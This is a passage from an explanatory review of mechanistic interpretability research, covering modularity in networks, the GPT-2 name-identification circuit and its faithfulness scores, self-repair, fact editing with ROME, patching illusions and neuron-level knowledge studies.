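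*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) subtracts directions associated with meaning or syntax from a model's activations. Subtracting the meaning directions left the similarity between sentences with matching syntax largely intact, but subtracting the syntax directions also reduced similarity in meaning. This is roughly half of a double dissociation, and it concerns the model's activations rather than what the model writes.

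Neuron-level ablations now provide good evidence for broader divisions. Han, Andreas and colleagues studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), using 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the most important 0.1% of neurons and replaced their activations with those from an altered version of the problem. This reduced accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by an average of 25.9%, compared with 2.5% in other domains. Disrupting the neurons for language tasks had almost no effect on reasoning.

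Even transformers therefore don't rely only on mixed neurons. A model could keep language and arithmetic in largely different neurons while mixing syntax and meaning within the same ones. The boundaries within language seem less clear. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that targeted lesions can isolate circuits for particular language functions, but the resulting patterns of impairment are highly entangled.

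### Earlier measures based on connections

Before this work, researchers had tried to find modules from the weights alone. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which the neurons are points and the absolute size of each weight is the strength of a link. They divided the neurons into 12 clusters, X₁ to X₁₂, and scored the division by its *normalised cut*:

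$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{\text{strength of links leaving } X_i}{\text{total strength of links at the neurons in } X_i}$$

This is close to Simon's criterion, since a low score means the links between clusters are weak. Untrained networks with four hidden layers scored between 10.2 and 10.4 out of a possible 12, so on average about 86% of the link strength at a cluster's neurons led out of the cluster. Training usually lowered the score. Large image classifiers were also more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 copies with shuffled weights. But this is an undemanding test, and *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

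A graph of neurons can't reveal modules that lie along directions combining several neurons. In this section's opening example, both neurons have equally strong links to whatever uses *x* and whatever uses *y*, so the graph shows no division. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that modularity in graph theory differs from modularity in engineering, where a module has a function. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tried to connect the two by ablating clusters from the graph and comparing them with random groups of neurons, and found some evidence that the clusters were specialised.

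Groups of neurons that are wired mostly separately don't necessarily specialise in different functions either. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two densely connected groups of neurons, fed each group its own image of a handwritten digit, and varied the number of connections between the groups. Even with about a tenth of the possible connections between them, the groups specialised only weakly. They specialised clearly only when they were almost completely disconnected.

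Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, defined modules by function instead, but looked for them among individual weights. They froze a trained network and learned a *mask* that kept only the weights needed for one task. In one experiment, a recurrent network had to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. With only the weights selected for the first pair, the network got 100% of that pair's sums right and 1% of the second pair's. When the researchers deleted only those weights, it got 2% of the first pair's sums right and 100% of the second pair's.

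The separation is clean, but the network had learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues found that sharing depended more on whether tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same operation. That may explain why Driscoll and colleagues' networks reused computations, since all their tasks used the same inputs and outputs. A mask is also found by search, so the sceptic's objection applies here too, although the test with the remaining weights partly answers it.

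### Distributed doesn't mean non-modular

The two diagonals show that a network can spread two jobs over all its neurons and still keep them separate. The tanh networks show that this happens in trained networks too. Anyone who says that a network lacks modules should therefore specify whether they looked for groups of neurons, weights or directions.

But a distributed network may also lack modules, and testing two functions at a time can miss this. In the earlier network that stored three features in two neurons, a linear map can perfectly separate any two of the features A, B and C, as long as the input is always one or the other. No invertible map can separate all three, because a plane has only two independent directions. Removing A while preserving B halves the reading for C. Saha and colleagues leave open whether their method extends to more than two functions, so their result supports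 a claim about Anti and DM1 but doesn't provide a complete list of the network's parts.

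## The circuit that picks a name in GPT-2

The search for separate subspaces covered two functions at a time. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had already tried to produce a more complete list of the components behind one behaviour of a real language model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model was tiny even then, but they knew of no larger attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour from end to end. Their circuit became a standard test case for later methods.

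Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task is called *indirect object identification*, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A simple rule solves it: find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, carry out this rule.

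They measured success by the *logit difference*, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this type, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name scored higher than the other name 99.3% of the time, but GPT-2 small ranks it above every other token on about 80% of prompts, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The circuit therefore describes how the model chooses between two names, but doesn't explain why it predicts a name at all.

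### One sentence, step by step

1. At the second "John", several heads detect the repetition. Duplicate-token heads attend straight back to the first "John". Induction heads get there by the same route as in the "Aunt Sally" example: previous-token heads have marked "went" as the word that followed "John", and the induction heads look for that mark. Both kinds of head write down where the first "John" was.
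2. At the final "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) pick up this information from the second "John". They add it to the queries of later heads, which steers those heads' attention away from "John".
3. Also at "to", three *name-mover heads* attend to the names. With "John" suppressed, most of their attention goes to "Mary", and they copy "Mary" to the output.

Two *negative name movers* do the opposite of step 3, lowering the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging reduces the training penalty when the model is confidently wrong. The remaining eight heads are backups, which the team found by accident.

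Step 1 mainly passes a position to step 2, not a name. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the repetition-detecting heads with outputs from other sentences. When those sentences signalled a different position, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When the position was the same but the repeated name was different, it was less than 8% as large.

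### Working backwards from the output

To find the heads, Wang and colleagues started at the logits and traced influences back. They paired each sentence with a second sentence from the same template, but with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. Then they used *path patching*, which copies a head's activation from the second sentence into the first only along chosen routes. For example, patching just the route from a head to the logits shows the head's direct effect on the answer, because the change doesn't reach any other head.

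Only five heads had a large direct effect, three name movers and two negative name movers. Patching the paths into the name movers' queries then revealed the S-inhibition heads, and patching the paths into those heads' values revealed the repetition detectors.

The researchers tested the heads' functions separately, because a large effect doesn't show what a head does. They multiplied the vectors for names by each name mover's weights, as if the head had attended to that name alone, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. On random sequences of tokens, the duplicate-token and induction heads still attended to earlier repetitions in the expected way.

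### Three scores

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues kept the outputs of its heads only at the positions where they claimed each head performs its function, about 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They replaced every other head output with its average over the three-name sentences. These averages retain the information that a name comes next, but not which name occurred twice.

| Criterion | Test | Result |
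| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | Compare the circuit alone with the full model | A gap of 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference |
| Completeness | Remove the same heads from the circuit and from the model, and compare what is left | Small gaps for random sets and for whole classes, but gaps of up to 3.09 for sets found by a search for failures |
| Minimality | Remove one head from the circuit after removing a suitable set of others | Every head changes the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value |

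Completeness is the hardest of these tests to pass. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful. But if researchers have listed only one, removing its heads disables their circuit but not the model, which can still use the other. A gap of 3.09 out of 3.56 means that removing some combinations of heads affects the circuit and the model very differently.

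Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few other heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so it was the better circuit by that measure. It proved less complete when they removed heads at random or removed whole classes of heads, but both circuits did about equally badly when they searched for removals that would expose failures.

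### Heads that take over

The researchers found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now raised the score for "Mary". Before the removal, four of the eight heads with the largest effect had behaved much like name movers, two had attended equally to both names, and two had favoured "John".

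Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for this compensation, though it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

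They gave this model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed whole attention layers. For each layer they compared the *direct effect*, which is what the layer adds to the top answer's score, with the *total effect*, which includes the responses of all later layers. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally push the leading answer down, also pushed less when the answer had less support. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

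In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed heads one at a time from several models as they processed ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. On average, the models repaired some of the loss for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

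Perhaps 30% of this repair came from rescaling rather than from another part taking over. Before computing its scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Suppose a head supplies 0.5 of a total score of 9.5, and removing it shrinks the stream by 2%. Dividing by the smaller number raises the remaining 9 to about 9.18, so the score falls by 0.32 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

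Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it does. Instead of only removing a component's signal, they set it to a series of levels λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal from a prompt with the opposite answer. They then measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer, and fitted a line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

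A component with *own* = 1 and γ = −3 normally contributes −2, so it works against the answer. With the earlier signal gone, it contributes +1. The component follows the same formula in both cases, but an experimenter who saw only the second result might conclude that a backup had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a *counterweight*.

On true-or-false statements in four language models, 68 of the 81 later components tested had a reliable slope, rather than the flat line and then a jump expected of a component that switches on in an emergency. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three levels predicted the contributions at other levels within the normal range, with a median error of about 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights. In the true-or-false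 task, the rescaling of the stream explained at most 4.5% of the response, so Rushing and Nanda's 30% doesn't seem to be a general figure.

Experiments on a larger model, Pythia-410M, also suggest a gradual process. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information, one after another. As it did, the backup response grew and the heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it. But cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backups didn't reproduce the response. The backups must therefore depend on a less direct route through the model, and a line drawn between two components summarises that route without showing its steps.

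Compensation is not limited to name movers either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports it in 11 of 12 held-out tests, which covered the removal of name-mover, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads.

### Why noising and denoising find different circuits

Redundancy also affects how researchers search for circuits. In activation patching, *noising* puts corrupted activations into a normal run, and *denoising* puts normal activations into a corrupted run. As described earlier, the two methods disagree when a behaviour needs both of two components, or when either one is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls these arrangements AND and OR. Noising one component at a time reveals both components of an AND but misses an OR, because the other component still produces the behaviour, while denoising reveals the OR and misses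 the AND. The paper also describes a third arrangement, the ADDER, which sums its inputs, so either test shows part of the effect.

An induction head's match is roughly AND-like, since it needs both the mark at "went" and a query from the second "John". A name mover and its backup are roughly OR-like, since either can produce the behaviour. An automated search that noises one component at a time might start with the name mover and discard it because the behaviour doesn't change. Noising the backup then breaks the behaviour, so the search keeps the backup. If it had started with the backup, it would have kept the name mover instead. Either circuit is faithful but leaves out one of the two components.

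Chen and colleagues propose running both kinds of search. Connections that only noising finds belong to ANDs, those that only denoising finds belong to ORs, and those that both find belong to ADDERs. This works only if the two searches are equally strict, because otherwise some ADDERs end up in the wrong group. Chen and colleagues found that ORs typically link backup paths for the same function. The gates are an idealisation, though, because a counterweight responds by degrees, and whether it looks like half of an OR depends on how large a change the experimenter counts as a failure.

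### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, took the name circuit as it stood and varied the way of scoring it. The 87% turned out to depend on several choices:

- Wang and colleagues had specified connections between heads but ablated whole heads. Ablating connections instead, at the positions the circuit specifies, gave a median well over 100%, although this test matches their hypothesis best.
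- Replacing activations with those from a single three-name sentence, instead of an average, lowered the score, though the drop was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ablating at every position, instead of only where the circuit says a head is idle, also lowered it.
- Sentences that begin "When John and Mary" scored higher than those that begin "When Mary and John".

The circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Scoring each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues scored sentences individually, the middle half of the scores could span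 up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

These choices matter because "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". Setting a head's output to zero removes all the information it carries, including any signal that a name should come next. Replacing the output with its average over other name sentences preserves that signal. A circuit tested by zeroing heads must therefore predict that a name comes next as well as select which one, while a circuit tested with averages only has to select the name.

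Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One connection carries only the positions of tokens, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, but swapping in its value from another input changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under the first ablation but not the second, even though the program is known. Three automated search methods that had seemed to make mistakes on such models recovered the circuit perfectly once the same ablation was used both to define the correct circuit and to search for it.

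A faithfulness score, like the label on an arrow in a circuit diagram, therefore supports a true claim only alongside an explanation of what it measures. The 87% score is a fact about GPT-2 small if it is reported with the sentences, the ablation and the averaging method used to compute it. It has no definite meaning as a measure of how much of the mechanism the researchers have found.

### Different inputs, different circuits

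If a search can keep either half of an OR, a small change in its inputs could change which half it keeps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows how often this happens in a simpler task, copying. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and has to predict "D". The words came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common, or from a natural mixture. An automated search, run three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, produced 75 circuits.

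Circuits found for different bands overlapped almost as much as circuits found by repeating the search within one band on fresh samples of words, so their differences are weak evidence of specialisation. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number that appeared in either. Average overlap between bands ranged from 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model, and the averages within a band were only 0.013 to 0.032 higher. In the largest model, about a quarter of a band's connections turned up in all three searches, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other samples as on its own.

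Functional tests suggested that the circuits share a mechanism. Connections specific to one band achieved nothing alone. When they were added to the connections that all five conditions shared, the gain in accuracy on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on their own band. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model. Swapping internal states between sentences from different bands worked as well as swapping them within a band. However, the circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from common words got only 72% right on rarer words, compared with 92% for circuits from rarer words tested on common ones. The circuits from rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits from common words.

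To check whether these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In all six, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore tell two mechanisms apart, at least when they are this clearly separated.

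The results also depended on whether the test kept whole components or individual connections. When the researchers kept every outgoing connection of any component in the shared core, instead of only the connections the search had selected, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. This coarser test hides differences between circuits because it restores much of what the search removed. It doesn't always give higher scores, though, since Miller and colleagues got higher scores for the name circuit with the finer test.

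None of these experiments used the name task, where the sentence itself may matter more. Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits form clusters. Heads receive systematically different signals from one cluster to another, which Franco interprets as distinct mechanisms for identifying the right name. This is compatible with the copying results because changing the order of the names, unlike changing how common the words are, may change the structure of the problem. The copying study also compared connections between components, so it could have missed different signals travelling along the same connection.

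A difference between two circuit diagrams is weak evidence that the model uses two mechanisms. For word frequency, most of the difference comes from the search. For sentence structure, Franco's signals make it more likely that the mechanisms really differ, but swapping the signals between clusters would be a stronger test than observing that the signals differ.

### Which claims survive

The best evidence for the original account is that it correctly predicted how GPT-2 small would handle sentences unlike those used to build it. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that names Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives her something. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another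 "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the errors weren't caused simply by adding a sentence.

This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition, but it counts against the three-step rule taken literally. The rule would drop both names and leave nothing to output, yet the model still gave "Mary" the higher probability in 77% of cases. Wang and colleagues don't fully understand why, but they noticed that the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", a pattern that never occurs in the sentences they had analysed. The rule summarises well what the heads achieve together on ordinary examples, but it doesn't reliably describe what they compute when the examples change.

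The claims about individual heads are better supported. The name movers' weights copy names regardless of the sentence, and the path-patching results show where information about the repeated name travels. Later work has added to these claims without replacing the heads. The claim that the message is mostly a position is less secure because it comes from averages over 15 templates. Franco's clusters also suggest that the mixture of signals varies with the prompt.

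"Backup" is harder to defend as the name of a distinct job. Four of the eight backup heads already resembled name movers before anyone removed any heads, and many of the later heads that Ahmad and colleagues tested were already working against the correct answer. It would be more accurate to describe each late head as making a positive or negative contribution that depends on the other heads, and to use "name mover", "negative" and "backup" as labels for parts of that range. A good idealisation should allow this kind of correction, which changes the labels but keeps the heads.

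The number 26 partly reflects the researchers' choices. They counted only the eight strongest backups, and they counted no MLP layers because they left those running throughout. GPT-2 small can usually still do the task when any one MLP layer after the first is removed, but it fails when they are all removed. The list may not hold for other models. In a preliminary look at the next larger GPT-2, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads with large direct effects on the answer, but some of them didn't attend to either name.

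## Facts traced to a few layers or neurons

GPT-2 small's name circuit uses information in the prompt, but when a language model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", the information has to come from its weights. Researchers have tried to find the weights that hold such facts, usually by changing something inside the model. If the answer changes, they conclude that they have found where the model stores the fact. Experiments since 2022 have shown that this conclusion can be unreliable.

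### Causal tracing and fact editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching that takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that it no longer answers "Seattle".
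3. Run it a third time with the same noise, but restore one saved activation, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Repeating the third run for every layer and token shows which activations can restore the answer. Early and middle MLP layers scored highest, at the last token of the subject's name. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports the same tendency in a two-layer toy model, where the first MLP layer scored higher than the second.

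Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts at the places that tracing had picked out. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the output matrix *W* of an MLP layer as a memory that turns *keys* into *values*. The key is the activation vector that enters the matrix when the model reads a name, and the value is what the layer then adds to the residual stream. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives the example of making a model name England, not France, as the country whose president is Emmanuel Macron. The editor finds a value $v_*$ that leads to "England" and adds a correction Δ to the matrix, so that Macron's key $k_*$ now produces it:

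$$(W + \Delta)k_* \approx v_*$$

The correction has the form $\Delta = d\,u^\top$, where $d = v_* - Wk_*$ is the change the editor wants in the layer's output and *u* is a vector whose dot product with $k_*$ is 1. Suppose Macron's key is (1, 0) and another politician's key is (0.6, 0.8). With *u* = (1, 0), the edit also shifts the other politician's output by 0.6*d*. With *u* = (1, −0.75), that output doesn't change, because the dot product of *u* and the other politician's key is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. ROME uses statistics about typical keys to choose a *u* that keeps such side effects small.

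When Meng and colleagues trained the model GPT-J further on each new fact, it learned the fact every time but got nearly 90% of the test prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong. ROME's edits, by contrast, carried over to rephrased prompts and were specific to their subject. They worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, as tracing had suggested. Meng and colleagues took these results as evidence of an understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

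### Editing works in the wrong places too

That argument rests on averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a particular fact to a particular layer helps in choosing which layer to edit, and found that it hardly does. Edits could overwrite a fact in layers where tracing gave it a low score. Once they accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing score added almost nothing to their predictions of whether an edit would succeed.

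They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The tracing score helped predict success for only one kind, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. That task is nearly the same as the tracing experiment, yet the score explained only about 3% more of the variation in success.

ROME's formula doesn't require the edited layer to have held the old fact, so an edit can succeed in the wrong place. If a layer's output for Macron had nothing to do with France, *d* would be whatever it takes to produce "England", and the correction could still work. The editor only needs a layer whose keys distinguish Macron from other people and whose output can affect the answer. Tracing may still correctly identify the layers the model normally uses to recall a fact, but a successful edit is poor evidence that it does.

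An edit can also override a fact without removing it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who checked only whether the models still answered questions about it could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

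### A patch that uses a dormant pathway

Patching activations can mislead in a similar way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction may change a model's output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

A network with three neurons, modelled on their simplest example, is enough to see the problem. For an input *x*, the neurons' activations are *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice the second activation plus the third. Neuron 1 tracks the input but has no connection to the output. Neuron 2 has a strong connection to the output but is *dormant*, meaning that it stays at 0 whatever the input. Only neuron 3 passes the input on. An experimenter who didn't know this might run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5:

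| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the diagonal of neurons 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Input 1, with neurons 1 and 2 both replaced | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal patch changes the output exactly as if the input had been 5, even though neuron 3 hasn't changed. The two runs differ along the diagonal only because of neuron 1, but moving along the diagonal also activates neuron 2, which changes the output. Ablation doesn't expose the mistake either, because removing the component along the diagonal reduces the output to 0, as we would expect if the diagonal really carried the input. Replacing both neurons, as in the last row, does expose it, because this copies everything along the diagonal, and more, yet has no effect.

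Makelov and colleagues found directions like this for the name task in GPT-2 small and for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They also showed that a patch of this kind in an MLP layer is closely related to a rank-one edit of that layer's weights. This would help explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that tracing didn't pick out.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling these cases illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al.*, they showed that the definition also rules out explanations that seem sensible, and attributed the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. When information is spread over several neurons, a direction can help researchers predict and control a model's behaviour even if some of its components do nothing by themselves.

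This is a good defence of the direction as a tool. Someone who only wanted to set the three-neuron network's output could use the diagonal on any pair of inputs without making a mistake, so the diagonal is a useful fiction for that purpose. It is a bad guide to disabling the network, because someone who cut neuron 2's connection after seeing the diagonal patch work through it would achieve nothing.

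### The Lion King neurons

Researchers usually find directions by searching for ones that have the desired effect, which gives them many chances to find a misleading one. Neurons are at least units the network already has. In late 2026, several researchers argued for returning to neurons.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, and about 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem polysemantic came to respond to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

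In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested short descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers used descriptions to simulate strong activations, the simulations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The descriptions worked well for individual neurons, but these results don't show whether a handful of neurons can hold a fact.

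Goodfire's Lion King demonstration seems to show that facts can be traced to a few neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) recounts how Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about the Pride Lands with "Scar", the film's villain. The researchers had used an attribution graph, a map of estimated influences inside the model, to identify a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. When they removed the group, the model answered "Simba", the film's hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

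The comparison with random neurons shows that the amount of damage alone doesn't explain the changed answer. But "Simba" also comes from *The Lion King*, so the model must have kept some knowledge of the film after losing the group. The demonstration also doesn't show whether all 18 neurons were needed, or whether a different set would have had the same effect.

Yavuz studied these questions in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, because Goodfire's model was too large for the available hardware. The experiments therefore didn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons, and Yavuz doesn't claim to refute the original result. Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons and tested all 2¹² (4,096) subsets of each group.

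### Neurons that matter for every capital

In Study 1, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the *margin*, the logit difference between the correct answer and the alternative. Zeroing the 12 selected neurons reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and the pattern was nearly the same when Yavuz rephrased the questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons reduced the margin by 24%.

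Yavuz's results suggest that these neurons don't hold knowledge about capitals. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of only 0.12. The same neuron was the strongest for all ten questions, even when the two options swapped places.

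As in the name circuit, setting activations to zero removes even a signal that is the same for every input, while replacing them with realistic values preserves it. These neurons carry a nearly constant signal that the model needs to answer well, but almost no information specific to the question. Zeroing them therefore harms the answers even though they don't carry the facts.

### From Scar to Simba in smaller models

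Study 2 used questions that require two steps, or *hops*. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba and then work out that Scar killed Simba's father. Yavuz calls Simba the *bridge*. For the questions that each model could answer, Yavuz recorded the activations of 12 selected neurons while the model processed the first-hop question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and copied them in while it processed the two-hop question.

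This often made the model prefer the bridge to the correct answer. Random neurons never did.

| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions where the group flips the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the Lion King answer | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Median smallest subset, over all flipped questions | 4 neurons | 2 neurons | 2 neurons |
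| Flipped questions where subsets with no neuron in common each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

For some questions a single neuron was enough, so the full group of 12 was much larger than necessary. In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, an experimenter could have presented either of two completely different sets of neurons as the cause.

This resembles the rival circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in toy networks, but separate subsets need not be separate copies of a fact. Suppose eight neurons each reduce the margin by 1.1 when patched. If the margin starts at 4, patching any four flips the answer, so the first four and the last four are each sufficient. If it starts at 6, a flip takes six neurons, and any two sets of six must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases, and only the starting margin differs.

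Yavuz's results fit this explanation fairly well. Yavuz found separate sufficient subsets in 13 of the 15 flipped cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. The exact split is only suggestive, because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results. Adding up the neurons' individual effects, with some scaling down, explained most of the variation between subsets. A count of alternative subsets should be reported with the original margin, because a less confident answer is easier to flip.

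### Does the group hold Simba?

The patching groups in Study 2 have a better claim to specific content than the neurons in Study 1. The two groups look alike on the usual checks, with random neurons and rephrased questions, and differ when other questions come in:

| Test | Capital questions | Two-hop questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervene on random neurons | Almost no effect | No flips |
| Rephrase the question | Subsets rank almost the same | Subsets rank almost the same |
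| Use the same neurons on other questions | Margin falls by 24%, compared with 27% originally | Margin falls by 9% to 18%, compared with 152% to 189% originally |
| Insert activations from other questions of the same type | Almost no effect | Margin falls by 85% to 92% |

(A fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the alternative. The ranges cover the medians for the three models.)

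The third row shows that the two-hop groups are closely tied to their own questions. The fourth shows that their activations matter, but it also weakens the claim that the groups encode the bridge. Activations from an unrelated two-hop question contain nothing about Simba, yet inserting them typically did about half as much damage as inserting the matching ones. Part of the shift from Scar to Simba therefore comes from a general disruption of the answer. Yavuz doesn't claim that the groups encode the bridge exclusively.

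Disruption alone could make "Simba" the answer because the models tend to make that mistake anyway. Before any intervention, they could answer nearly every individual hop but got only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-hop questions right, and their wrong answer was typically the bridge. When Yavuz zeroed a separately chosen group of 12 neurons, the correct answer's logit fell by a median of 5.4, while the bridge's rose by 2.7 (only 0.5 in Qwen3-1.7B). "Simba" can therefore become the top answer mainly because the logit for "Scar" falls. Goodfire's experiment also removed neurons, so its result may have the same explanation.

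Patching from the first-hop question gives better evidence of what the neurons represent, since it both raised the bridge's logit by 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7. A more demanding test would keep the bridge but change the second hop. If a group of neurons represents "Simba", copying its activations from the first-hop question into "Who marries the main character of The Lion King?" should change the answer from "Nala" to "Simba" too. Yavuz tested rephrasings with the same answer and questions with different bridges, but not questions with the same bridge and a different second hop. Testing these would help separate neurons that represent Simba from neurons that only help the model get from Simba to Scar.

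Even a neuron with specific content may hold much less than a fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An experimenter who studied only the Gospel question might mistake it for a Bible neuron.

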